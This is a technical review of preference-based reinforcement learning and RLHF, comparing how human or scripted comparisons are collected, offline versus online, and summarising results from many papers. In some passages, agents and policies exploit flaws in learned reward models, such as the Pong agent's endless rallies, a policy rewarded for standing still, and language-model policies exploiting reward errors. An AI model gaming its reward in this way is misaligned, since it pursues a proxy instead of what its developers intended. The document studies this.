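Christiano and colleagues (2017) began by asking raters to compare clips from an untrained agent. They then cut the rate of comparisons by about half each time the agent's total number of steps doubled. This schedule gave the reward model a reasonable start and saved some comparisons for behaviour that only appeared later. For every pair of clips they showed to raters, they scored about ten candidate pairs with three reward models. Raters saw the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

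Raters needed a while to understand what was happening in a very short clip, and beyond that point their rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. As a compromise, Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clip length at which rating time was roughly proportional to length.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that received the true reward. With 1,400 scripted answers, they slightly outperformed those agents. A likely reason is that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success, which made it easier to learn from than the true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient.

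Seven Atari games were harder. Raters gave 5,500 answers per game, and training on these often worked about as well as training on 3,300 scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the gap: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated answers on a narrow range of situations. The comparison is rough, because each human result comes from a single run and the scripted results are averages of three or five. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the answers.

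Human answers did better than scripted ones on a four-legged robot called Ant, where the instructions told raters to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In the driving game Enduro, raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent beat one trained with the game's own score. In both cases, the raters' criteria differed somewhat from the hidden reward and were easier to learn from. People can also teach behaviour that has no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took one researcher less than an hour.

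Christiano and colleagues then tested the effect of asking questions throughout training by collecting the same number of scripted answers all at the beginning instead. The agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to be interleaved with training.

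The experiment shows only that comparisons of early behaviour are a poor guide to later behaviour. A scripted labeler always gives the same answer to the same question, so the age of the answers can't have mattered. The results differed because of which clips the labeler compared, and clips from the beginning of training showed an agent that could barely play. A stored dataset of mixed or skilled play might have worked much better, but the experiment didn't include one.

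Choosing questions by disagreement had a less consistent effect. In some tasks it made the agents worse than random questions did.

### More economical loops and imperfect labelers

In 2021 Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel introduced PEBBLE, which became a common starting point for later work. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes it as improving the 2017 loop with unsupervised pre-training and off-policy learning with relabeling. Pre-training lets the agent practise moving before anyone compares clips, so the first clips are more varied. Off-policy algorithms can learn from stored experience. PEBBLE recalculates the rewards of this experience whenever the reward model changes and then reuses it, so it needs fewer runs in the environment.

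The same three researchers and Anca Dragan published the B-Pref benchmark that year. Its simulated teachers are irrational in various ways, because a method that works with a perfect labeler may fail with a careless one. This makes the test harder, but the researchers still choose the errors and add them to a known reward. A good result therefore shows that a method tolerates those errors, which may differ from the ones people make.

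### Recordings that make rewards unnecessary

Shin and colleagues' method selects recorded clips for comparison when several reward models disagree about them. Before testing it, they checked whether standard benchmarks could reveal a bad reward model. They replaced every reward in recordings from D4RL, a widely used collection, with either the dataset's average or zero, then trained policies as usual.

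| Recordings | Score with true rewards | With a constant reward | With zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper robot, expert behaviour | 572 | 617 | 428 |
| HalfCheetah robot, medium-quality behaviour | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Medium-sized maze, varied journeys | 135 | 31 | 35 |

For the two robots, an uninformative reward did about as well as the real one, or better. Offline algorithms tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour, and the algorithm in this test imitates it when the reward is zero. If the recordings already show the task done fairly well, imitation is enough. Rewards matter in the maze because its recordings show journeys to many places, and only the reward identifies the right destination. Christiano and colleagues had guarded against a related problem by removing early endings from their tasks, such as an episode stopping when the robot falls over, because the agent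 can learn something about its goal from them.

A high score on many D4RL tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anything from comparisons. Shin and colleagues kept five tasks on which the uninformative rewards did clearly worse. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the true reward gives 100. With ten comparisons in a small maze, the score was 94 when half of the questions were chosen by disagreement between the reward models, and 78 when all ten were random. Using disagreement also gave higher scores in the larger maze (86 against 72), on HalfCheetah (114 against 96) and in a simulated kitchen (105 against 80). In a traffic simulation, random questions gave the higher score (110 against 89), although the paper's discussion says that disagreement was better on all five tasks. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

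A policy can also learn behaviour that no single recording shows in full. Shin and colleagues taught a robot to circle a maze using clips of it travelling between random points, none of which contained a complete circuit. The offline algorithm joined pieces of the circuit from the clips. In another test, they recorded 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole attached. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 out of 200 steps in the recordings, and for 111 steps under the learned policy.

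In a pilot study, six people answered questions about recordings. All six successfully taught the circuit task, and in the medium maze the best method scored 123, compared with 135 using the true reward. So a small group of people could supply usable answers, at least for goals as simple as a destination or a direction.

### Asking about value instead of reward

*OPRIDE* starts from an objection to choosing questions by how much reward models disagree. Suppose two actions both lead to a dead end, and the models disagree strongly about which is less bad. Asking about them would settle the disagreement but wouldn't help find a good policy, because a good policy takes neither action.

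The method therefore trains a value function for each reward model, which estimates future reward as well as immediate reward. It then looks for two clips, τ₁ and τ₂, and two value functions, Vᵢ and Vⱼ, that maximise

|(Vᵢ(τ₁) − Vⱼ(τ₁)) − (Vᵢ(τ₂) − Vⱼ(τ₂))|

If Vᵢ gives the clips values of 8 and 3, and Vⱼ gives them 4 and 6, the result is |4 − (−3)| = 7. Vᵢ rates the first clip 5 higher and Vⱼ rates the second 2 higher, so the judge's answer will be strong evidence against one of the functions. When training the final policy, OPRIDE also uses a smaller discount factor wherever the value functions disagree most, which reduces the influence of doubtful predictions about the distant future.

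The main tests allowed just ten scripted answers per task. OPRIDE averaged 65 on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, compared with 57 for the best competing method and 30 for the method of Shin and colleagues. On six navigation tasks, the averages were 57, 53 and 27, respectively.

An experiment on seven Meta-World tasks varied only how questions were chosen, keeping the smaller discount factor in every version. The average score across tasks was 58 with random questions, 57 with questions chosen by disagreement about reward, and 83 with OPRIDE's rule. Active questioning therefore helped only with the right criterion, which may explain why Christiano and colleagues found so little benefit from theirs.

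*OPRIDE* also repeats the check with uninformative rewards. The recordings for each task contain 50 runs of a noisy but competent program and 950 that are mostly random, a mixture meant to make the reward matter. Yet on the task of pushing an object to a target, a reward of zero scored 57.5 and OPRIDE's learned reward scored 59.1. The method of Shin and colleagues scored 10.6 on that task, and it scored below the zero reward on six of the seven tasks in the check. With so few answers, a wrongly fitted reward can be worse than none, and some of OPRIDE's lead over its competitors comes from avoiding this.

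More answers helped up to a point. On a hammering task, the score rose from 50 with 10 answers to 76 with 20, but only to 80 with 100. On a disassembly task, it rose from 27 to 31 to 38 with the same numbers of answers. The disassembly score was still low when further questions had almost stopped helping, so something other than a shortage of answers was limiting it, such as the recordings or the offline algorithm.

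In a further test, fifteen human evaluators with gaming experience each compared 50 pairs of recorded clips for each of five Atari games. OPRIDE beat four other methods on all five games, scoring 257 in Breakout against 154 for the next best. The results suggest that OPRIDE keeps its advantage when people make real errors, but they don't show how much those errors affect performance, because there is no matching set of scripted answers.

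### Inferring comparisons nobody made

Another way to ask fewer questions is to assume that preferences are transitive. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, a program can add "A beats C" to the training data without asking. Hwang and colleagues explicitly assume in their version, SeqRank, that every pair of clips has a winner and that preferences never form a cycle.

SeqRank collects new clips during training, as PEBBLE does, and compares each one with a clip the judge has already seen. The simpler variant always uses the previous clip, while the better one uses the best clip so far. If the judge prefers the new clip to the best so far, it must also be better than every clip the previous best had beaten, directly or indirectly. If the new clip loses, the judge's answer yields only one pair.

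The average yield is easy to work out. The n-th clip in a random order is the best so far with probability 1/n, in which case it gives n − 1 pairs. Otherwise it gives one. The expected number is

(1/n)(n − 1) + (1 − 1/n) = 2(n − 1)/n

This approaches two pairs per answer. Comparing each clip with the previous one gives about 1.39.

With the same number of scripted answers, comparing with the champion raised average reward by 29 per cent over independent pairs on five walking and running tasks. On six robot-arm tasks, it raised the average success rate from 66 to 82 per cent. The simpler variant barely helped on the arm tasks, and on one of them the success rate fell from 68 to 56 per cent. Many of these experiments used at least 10,000 answers per task, far more than people gave in any of the human studies here.

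Thirty-five people also tried the methods. Five of them trained agents from scratch with 200 answers each, and agents trained with the champion variant earned 48 per cent more reward than those trained with independent pairs. The others adjusted agents already trained on scripted answers. Participants rated their satisfaction with the champion variant 3.9 out of 5, against 2.2 for independent pairs, and said that comparing each clip with their current favourite was convenient. Some of the benefit may therefore come from easier questions rather than from the inferred pairs.

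*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces LiRE, a method that builds ranked lists of recorded clips by binary insertion. The judge compares a new clip with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on until the clip has a place or ties with another. A list with seven places needs at most three questions per clip. LiRE limits each list to 100 answers before starting a new one, because longer lists need more questions per clip.

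LiRE obtained about 11 pairs per answer in practice, but from a less varied set of clips. It used about one clip for every two answers, whereas independent pairs use four. On a task in which a robot arm closes a box, LiRE reached a success rate of 89 per cent with 1,000 answers, compared with 17 per cent for a standard method and 93 per cent for the true reward. On a sweeping task it did worse than the standard method, succeeding 76 per cent of the time against 91.

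Only part of the gain came from the lists. LiRE also replaces the exponential in the Bradley-Terry formula with a linear function, so that a clip's chance of winning is its share of the two clips' combined score. Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to linear scores of about 2.7, 7.4 and 20, so the gaps between the best clips are much larger. Choi and colleagues measured the effects of the two changes separately, with 500 answers in each case.

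| Task | Independent pairs, exponential | Ranked lists, exponential | Independent pairs, linear | Ranked lists, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 10% | 23% | 11% | 52% |
| Turn a dial | 50% | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Pull a lever | 51% | 58% | 70% | 96% |

The linear function accounts for nearly all of the improvement on the dial, while both changes are needed on the box. The ranking of clips doesn't determine the distances between them, and these results show that an assumption about those distances can greatly affect the final policy. When Choi and colleagues also gave SeqRank the linear function, its average success rate with 500 answers was 62 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for LiRE.

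### When the answers are wrong

An error in an independent comparison produces one wrong training label, but an error in building a ranked list can produce several. Suppose a new clip is better than all seven clips in a correctly ranked list. If the judge wrongly places it below the middle clip and answers the next two questions correctly, it ends up fourth from the bottom. The program then produces four wrong labels, one for each of the clips ranked above it.

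Yet wrong labels don't necessarily become more common overall. If the judge errs 30 per cent of the time, independently on each question, and the new clip is equally likely to belong in any of the eight positions, about 22 per cent of the seven resulting labels are wrong on average. Many errors move a clip only a short distance, so its order relative to most of the list stays correct. The wrong labels are clustered, however, and the calculation assumes that the existing list is right.

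This helps to explain why LiRE's performance fell less than that of independent pairs when Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30 per cent of the scripted answers. On the lever task, LiRE with 30 per cent errors beat independent pairs with none. Ties were more of a problem for LiRE, which lost its advantage on a button-pressing task when the labeler called clips equal unless their rewards differed by twice the usual amount.

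People can violate a ranking in ways other than random reversals. For example, a judge who prefers whichever tea-carrying run is better on two of three criteria can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. After the first two answers, SeqRank would record that A beats C, although the judge would always choose C. Repeating those two questions would only reinforce the false inference. Scripted labelers based on a single reward can't produce a consistent cycle like this, so the simulations can't measure how much damage it would do. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that transitivity may not always hold and say that LiRE also worked with human raters. That is useful evidence about performance, but a policy can improve even if its raters would reject some of the inferred preferences.

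The gain from inference itself can also be small. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) study reward models that learn the wrong cue. In one of their grid worlds, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. The recorded agents usually stop only at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward still water. The agent can then earn reward by standing still anywhere.

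Chen and colleagues' method, IMPEC, chooses the trajectory whose position in a ranking would be most informative for the reward model, places it by insertion sort, and infers how it compares with every other trajectory in the list. On the easier tasks, each method received 300 scripted answers. IMPEC used half on random pairs and half on sorting, while the standard method used all of them on random pairs. Average return was 17.7 with IMPEC and 8.7 with the standard method in a world with lava, and 18.1 and 12.9 in an empty one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, with only five runs per method, the evidence for most of these gains was weak.

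Chen and colleagues also counted failures in 25 runs of each version. The standard method failed six times and IMPEC twice. IMPEC without inferred pairs failed three times, so inference accounts for at most one of the four failures avoided, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. Sorting may help mainly because it connects comparisons that would otherwise be isolated. On one harder task, IMPEC's data linked 405 trajectories with 791 pairs, while the standard method's linked 538 trajectories with 594 pairs. The experiments kept errors in the answers rare, and Chen and colleagues warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to them.

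Ranking clips and choosing questions well partly compete for the same budget of answers. Ten answers can sort only about five clips, and *OPRIDE* reports that, with few answers, its rule for choosing questions beat LiRE on nine of ten Meta-World tasks. When Choi and colleagues added disagreement-based selection to LiRE, it helped on two tasks and hurt on a third, possibly because it kept selecting similar clips that were hard to tell apart.

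### Better questions or new behaviour

Most of these studies improve one way of collecting comparisons without measuring it against the other. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put several on the same scale. Their own method, Sim-OPRL, asks about behaviour that a learned model of the environment has imagined:

1. Fit several models of how actions change the environment, using only the recordings.
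2. Fit several reward models to the answers so far.
3. For each reward model, find a policy that does well in the learned environment, with a penalty for entering situations where the environment models disagree.
4. Run these policies in the learned environment and select two imagined trajectories whose comparison the reward models predict differently.
5. Have the judge compare them, then repeat from step 2.

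The questions concern policies that might be best, as in OPRIDE. The penalty keeps the imagined behaviour close to what the recorded data supports. Performance dropped when Pace and colleagues removed the penalty.

They counted how many scripted answers each method needed to score within 20 points of the best policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The online method in the last column runs its policies in the real environment and collects answers about the results.

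| Task | Random recorded pairs | Recorded pairs chosen by uncertainty | Imagined trajectories | New trajectories from the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small artificial problem | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah robot | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Treatment of simulated sepsis patients | Not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

On the grid world, the four rooms and HalfCheetah, asking better questions cut the number of answers needed by more than half without collecting any new trajectories. Collecting trajectories in the real environment then removed another 28 to 39 per cent. For the simulated sepsis patients, whose responses are harder to model, it removed two thirds of the remaining answers. The benefit of new trajectories thus depends on how well the environment can be modelled from the existing recordings.

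The last column overstates the value of asking about fresh behaviour, because the online method also uses its new runs to improve its model of the environment. Offline learners also benefit from knowing more about the environment. On the small artificial problem, Sim-OPRL needed fewer answers when Pace and colleagues gave it more recordings. The table also omits the drawbacks of collecting new runs. In medicine, asking doctors a few hundred extra questions may be preferable to experimenting on patients.

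Human raters may have trouble judging imagined trajectories. Experiments with a scripted labeler don't test for this, because a program can add up the rewards of any sequence of states, however strange. A doctor would have to judge the history of a patient who never existed, and might find it implausible or misleading. Pace and colleagues point out that synthetic patients can also let hospitals avoid showing real records to raters.

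The simulations support choosing questions well more strongly than they support any general rule in favour of online collection. A few well-chosen questions can be enough when the recordings contain the necessary pieces, as in the maze, but thousands of correct answers were not enough in the Pong experiment, where the recordings showed only an untrained agent's poor play. The human tests do not settle whether online collection is better. Participants judged recorded clips in the studies by Shin and colleagues and in *OPRIDE*, and clips from agents in training in those by Christiano and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues, but no study had the same people judge equal numbers of both.

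## Experiments with language models

Most experiments that compare online with offline training of language models use a reward model to label the fresh responses, so they test whether new responses help when the set of human comparisons stays fixed. Fewer experiments test whether training benefits more from human comparisons of responses the language model has just written during training than from comparisons of other responses.

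People supplied some of the stored comparisons in these experiments. Models or automatic checks supplied all the new ones.

### Stored and fresh responses with the same loss

Tang and colleagues ran the comparison that framed much of the later debate. They used one loss function, called IPO, for both kinds of training. For a prompt with a winning response w and a losing response l, the loss is

( log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − log[π(l)/π₀(l)] − m )²

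where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting model and m is a fixed target. As in DPO, the log ratios act as scores. DPO always gains a little from widening the gap between them, while IPO penalises a gap that is larger than m as well as one that is smaller.

Tang and colleagues began with four public datasets of human comparisons, covering summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers and side-by-side votes on chatbots. For each dataset, they trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters to stand in for people, and replaced the human judgments with the model's. The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For online training, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to label new responses from the policy. The standard run had 4,000 steps of 32 pairs, so the online policy learned from 128,000 new pairs, none of them labelled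 by the golden model.

Two policies trained for the same number of steps can end up at very different distances from the starting model, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from that model. They used the golden model to measure how often each policy beat a strong policy that had trained with direct access to the golden model.

On all four datasets, win rates rose as the policies moved away from the starting model, then fell as the policies began to exploit errors in what they had learned. At equal divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline ones. Their best win rates were also higher on every dataset, with the largest differences on summaries and helpful answers. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings offline and only one online, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the offline method's lower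 win rates.

### Five explanations and a shuffled dataset

Tang and colleagues then tested five possible reasons for the gap: better coverage, better responses, more accurate judging, the form of the loss and the size of the policy.

To test coverage, they saved every pair that the online run had generated and labelled. Training a new policy on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline. The shuffled dataset contains exactly the same responses and labels as the online run, but it improved offline training only slightly. The chatbot votes may be an exception, since the shuffled data brought the offline policy much closer to the online one there. Performance held steady under light shuffling and fell markedly only when the pairs had moved far from their original places.

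A learner that found the exact minimum of the loss over the whole dataset would reach the same result whatever the order of the data. The order must therefore matter because gradient training moves in small steps from the current policy. This effect differs from the one in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, whose proof assumes that each round fits its batch exactly. Either effect could explain that paper's experiments, in which on-policy DPO beat off-policy DPO and improved steadily from round to round.

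Better responses did not close the gap between offline and online training either. Tang and colleagues used the final online policies, which had high win rates, to generate both responses in every pair, and labelled the pairs with the golden model. A policy trained offline on these pairs was only slightly better than the starting model and far worse than the policies that generated its training data.

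A policy trained with IPO can also be used to judge which of two responses is better, by comparing its log ratios for them. The separate preference models reached about 70 to 90 per cent accuracy on their training data, while the offline policies peaked at around 70 per cent. The offline policies that judged more accurately did not produce noticeably better responses. The online policies produced better responses than the offline ones, but judged the stored pairs with less than 50 per cent accuracy.

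Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with a simpler loss that only raises the probability of the winning response. The gap between online and offline training remained on most datasets. With this loss, shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so coverage explains more of the gap than it does under IPO. The gap narrowed only slowly with larger policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

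Keeping the stored data close to the starting model did help. Offline training worked better when the starting model had written at least one response in each pair than when more advanced policies had written both. Neither coverage nor quality alone explained the gap, and the evidence favours an explanation based on how closely the data match what the policy would currently write. However, the experiments used models that were already well behind the best of 2024, and the preferences came from a model rather than from people.

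### Judging may be easier than writing

The advantage of fresh responses is puzzling when a reward model labels them. The reward model was trained on the stored comparisons, so its labels can't add any information about people's preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the advantage disappears under idealised conditions. If reward models and policies can represent the same scoring functions, and training always finds the exact optimum, standard RLHF and direct offline training produce the same policy.

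They then tried to recreate those conditions on a summarisation task. The reward model and the policy started from the same checkpoint and used the same human comparisons, and DPO trained both the offline and the online policies with the same settings. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The online policies still won more often in comparisons judged by GPT-4o. A round of online training even improved a policy that was already trained offline on the same comparisons.

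Extra training doesn't explain this, because a second pass of offline DPO did not close the gap. Swamy and colleagues also considered whether additional samples make the best policy easier to find, even without adding information. When they nearly tripled the number of prompts in online training, the win rate barely changed.

The experiments compared two kinds of reward model. A "global" model reads the whole response and gives it one score. A "local" model adds up the log probabilities that a language model assigns to each token, which is close to how DPO represents rewards. Starting from the same checkpoint and using the same data, global models predicted held-out human comparisons more accurately and were better at picking the best summary from a set of candidates.

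Swamy and colleagues explain this by a gap between generation and verification, in that recognising a good summary may be simpler than writing one. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data, fitting a reward model first is easier than learning a policy directly. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at selecting summaries as larger ones.

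If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage where judging is as hard as writing. In one test, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online training raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference summary. A judge would need to know the reference, and a writer who knew it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement, but another pass of offline training helped slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

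Other explanations also fit these results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a stored dataset covers them better. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that has not memorised the references will label fresh summaries badly, and training on bad labels should not help, whatever causes the usual gap.

Swamy and colleagues also trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the human comparisons, and the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. Under their explanation, the gap should eventually vanish as the number of comparisons grows, but the available dataset was too small to show this.

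### Getting the benefit from stored responses

If the advantage comes from a separate reward model, a learner may not need fresh responses to obtain it. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) tested this idea by comparing offline DPO with a version in which the policy generates new responses in three rounds and a separate preference model labels them. All the models learned from the same initial dataset, which a larger reward model had labelled. The three-round version won more often. The separate preference model was also better than the DPO policy at estimating how likely each response was to win and at judging newly generated responses.

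The offline method, DP3O, first fits a separate preference model, then uses its probabilities to adjust the labels on the stored pairs. Suppose the dataset records that A beat B, but the preference model gives A only a 60 per cent chance of winning. Ordinary DPO trains the policy as though A should always win. Averaging the recorded result with the model's estimate lowers the target to 80 per cent, so one lucky win has less influence.

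Zhang and colleagues report that DP3O performed about as well as the repeated version of DPO and took about 42 per cent less training time. This suggests that part of the repeated version's usual advantage comes from better labels and not from new responses. Tang and colleagues found that policies that judged responses more accurately did not generate better ones. The two findings are compatible because Tang and colleagues measured how well each policy could judge, whereas DP3O improves the labels the policy learns from.

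Liu and colleagues closed the gap by changing the loss. Offline training normally measures the policy's progress against a fixed starting model, but they updated this reference model during training, usually by setting it to the policy from the previous step. They also limited the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each token to between 0.22 and 4.48, so that a token outside that range no longer affects training.

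They tested the changes on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using the same reward model to label both stored and fresh responses. Ordinary online training achieved win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those of offline training. With the modified loss, offline training matched ordinary online training. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but closing the gap completely also required the limits on the ratio. For GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, the modified offline version ran more than six times as fast as the online one.

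The method performed significantly worse when Liu and colleagues trained only on the quarter of stored responses that were least likely under the starting model. This agrees with the evidence from Tang and colleagues that offline data should stay close to the starting model.

Liu and colleagues derive their changes from prospect theory, which holds that people choosing under uncertainty give too much weight to extreme outcomes. A 20 per cent chance of a large prize, for example, might feel like 30 per cent. Liu and colleagues argue that training should imitate people's distorted impression of what a model is likely to write. But they assume, without measuring it, that this impression has the same shape as in experiments with money. Their method also worked on mathematics problems with checkable answers, where human perception of probability has no obvious role, so the results are stronger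 evidence for the method than for the theory behind it.

### How fresh the responses need to be

Training can fall between fully online and fully offline. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how many times they updated the policy before copying it to the model that generates the responses. Training is fully online if the policy is copied after every update and offline if it is never copied. They started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and measured accuracy on a set of mathematics problems and win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following.

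| Training method | Updates between copies | Mathematics accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | No copies | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | Not reported |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | Not reported | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| Online GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% |

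Responses from a slightly outdated policy were almost as useful as fresh ones, as the mild shuffling of Tang and colleagues had suggested. For mathematics, waiting 100 updates between copies of the policy made no detectable difference. For general instructions, the researchers reported only shorter intervals, because 32 updates already covered the whole set of prompts and training with an interval of 100 was too unstable under the settings used for this task. Copying less often lets many machines generate responses in parallel while training continues.

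In the mathematics experiments, however, the labels weren't fixed. A program checked every new answer against the correct one, so fresh responses also brought new, accurate information. Only the experiment on general instructions used a reward model as standard RLHF does. That reward model favoured long responses, and Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which version of each policy to test.

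A reward model's errors can also make online training worse. *CroCo* (2026) studies training across languages on a model's own responses. In its experiments, offline DPO rose about 0.6 above its baseline within 200 steps and stayed there, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within about 0.2 of the baseline. The paper attributes this difference to the online policy continually adapting to the reward model's errors, whereas a stored dataset is scored only once. The offline responses also came from the model itself, so the stored data was already close to the policy being trained, which Tang and colleagues found useful.

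### New answers about an improving model

All these experiments leave open how many comparisons a developer could save by collecting them during training. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, addressed that question at Google DeepMind. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 varied prompts, including writing, coding, science and reading comprehension. Each prompt yielded one choice between two responses, and the choices arrived in batches of 64. They compared four procedures:

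- **Offline:** The starting model writes all the responses. After collecting every choice, the researchers fit a reward model and use it to train the policy.
- **Periodic:** The researchers repeat the offline procedure after every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. The latest policy writes the next responses, and the reward model and policy then start again from their initial states and learn from all the choices collected so far.
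- **Online:** The reward model and policy both change after every batch. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compares two of them at random.
- **Information-directed:** Training proceeds as in the online procedure, but the program chooses the two responses whose comparison should be most informative.

The information-directed procedure estimates how uncertain the reward model is in order to choose a pair. The reward model has a large shared network that processes the response and a small network, called a head, that turns the result into a score. Asghari and colleagues added an ensemble of 100 more heads. Each combines a fixed random network with one that learns from the choices, so the heads' scores differ at first and converge where the data are informative. The additions increased the number of parameters by well under 5 per cent.

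Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that one response will win, and the program picks the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. If half the heads predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the variance is 0.16. If all of them predict 0.5, it is zero. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, but only when the heads disagree would the result of the comparison show which ones are wrong. In one example, the prompt was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The program chose to compare the responses "positive" and "Neutral", and ranked a comparison of "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." as the least informative.

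The policy learns from the reward model's predictions, including predictions about pairs that the judge never saw. For a response Y paired with Y′, the strength of the update is

P(Y beats Y′) − ½ + ε

A positive value makes Y more likely and a negative value makes it less likely. The last term, ε, is a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. Without it, performance improved for a while and then collapsed, as it did with earlier online methods.

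The program uses each pair in both orders. If Y has a 70 per cent chance of winning, the updates without the nudge are +0.2 for Y and −0.2 for Y′, which sum to zero. With an illustrative ε of 0.01, they become +0.21 and −0.19, so training slightly favours the responses that the policy already writes. The nudge may help because probability taken from a bad response may move to worse ones that nobody has compared, which is also how DPO can go wrong. Asghari and colleagues could also delay the collapse by training more slowly, or avoid it by stopping early, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

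### The tenfold saving and the thousandfold projection

The information-directed procedure needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This reduction of more than tenfold was measured within the range of the experiment. At that point, the periodic procedure had not yet collected any responses from an improved policy.

Choosing which pairs to compare accounts for only part of that saving. The online procedure compared random pairs and still did much better than offline training, so fresh responses, continuous updates and the nudge also contributed. A separate reward model mattered too, since when Asghari and colleagues updated the policy directly from the choices between responses, their best result was only somewhat better than offline training.

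The much larger figure in the paper, a saving of 1,000 times, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each procedure, where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. The curves predict that information-directed training with one million choices would match offline training with one billion. The largest experiment used 200,000 choices, so the projection extends the information-directed curve fivefold and the offline curve 5,000-fold.

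The result depends heavily on the fitted exponents. If the information-directed procedure with 20,000 choices matches the offline one with 200,000, its exponent b must be about 2.2 times as large to give a thousandfold saving at one million choices. A ratio of 1.5 would give a saving of about 70-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates would approach 100 per cent with enough data, but either might level off earlier.

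### What the simulated judge leaves untested

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback answered all 200,000 questions in place of people. For each question, it scored both responses, and the Bradley-Terry formula turned the difference between the scores into a probability. The program then drew the winner at random with that probability. Asghari and colleagues used a reward model much larger than the Gemma model so that its preferences would be complex, as people's are.

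Like other scripted labelers, however, the simulated judge has a consistent ranking of the responses to each prompt, and its errors are independent. The reward models in the experiment correctly assume the formula that generates its answers. With real raters, the heads' predictions for a pair might keep differing because people disagree about it, and the program could ask many questions about a disagreement that no reward model can resolve.

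The simulator also takes the same time to answer every question, while people might take longer to judge the pairs on which the heads disagree. To learn from 20,000 choices in batches of 64, developers would have to collect answers and update the model more than 300 times, waiting for raters each time.

The same simulator judged the final policies on 1,000 new prompts. A policy that had learned to exploit the simulator's peculiarities would have scored well, so the experiment can't show how many of the gains people would notice. The result is also hard for other laboratories to check, because the prompts are internal and the paper deliberately omits details needed to reproduce the method.

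### Other ways to choose what to compare

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration reported two- to fivefold savings on a much narrower range of prompts. Other recent studies report smaller benefits or none, and they measure them differently.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduced a method called DEPO, which encourages the policy to explore responses that differ in ways past comparisons have not covered. It represents each response by a list of numbers taken from inside a language model, and each pair by the difference ψ between the two lists. The exploration bonus is proportional to

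√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), where V = λI + the sum of ψψᵀ over past comparisons

Here λ is a small positive constant and I is the identity matrix. With a single feature and λ = 1, a pair that differs by 1 in that feature has a value of 1 before any comparisons. After 99 comparisons of such pairs, V is 100 and the value falls to 0.1.

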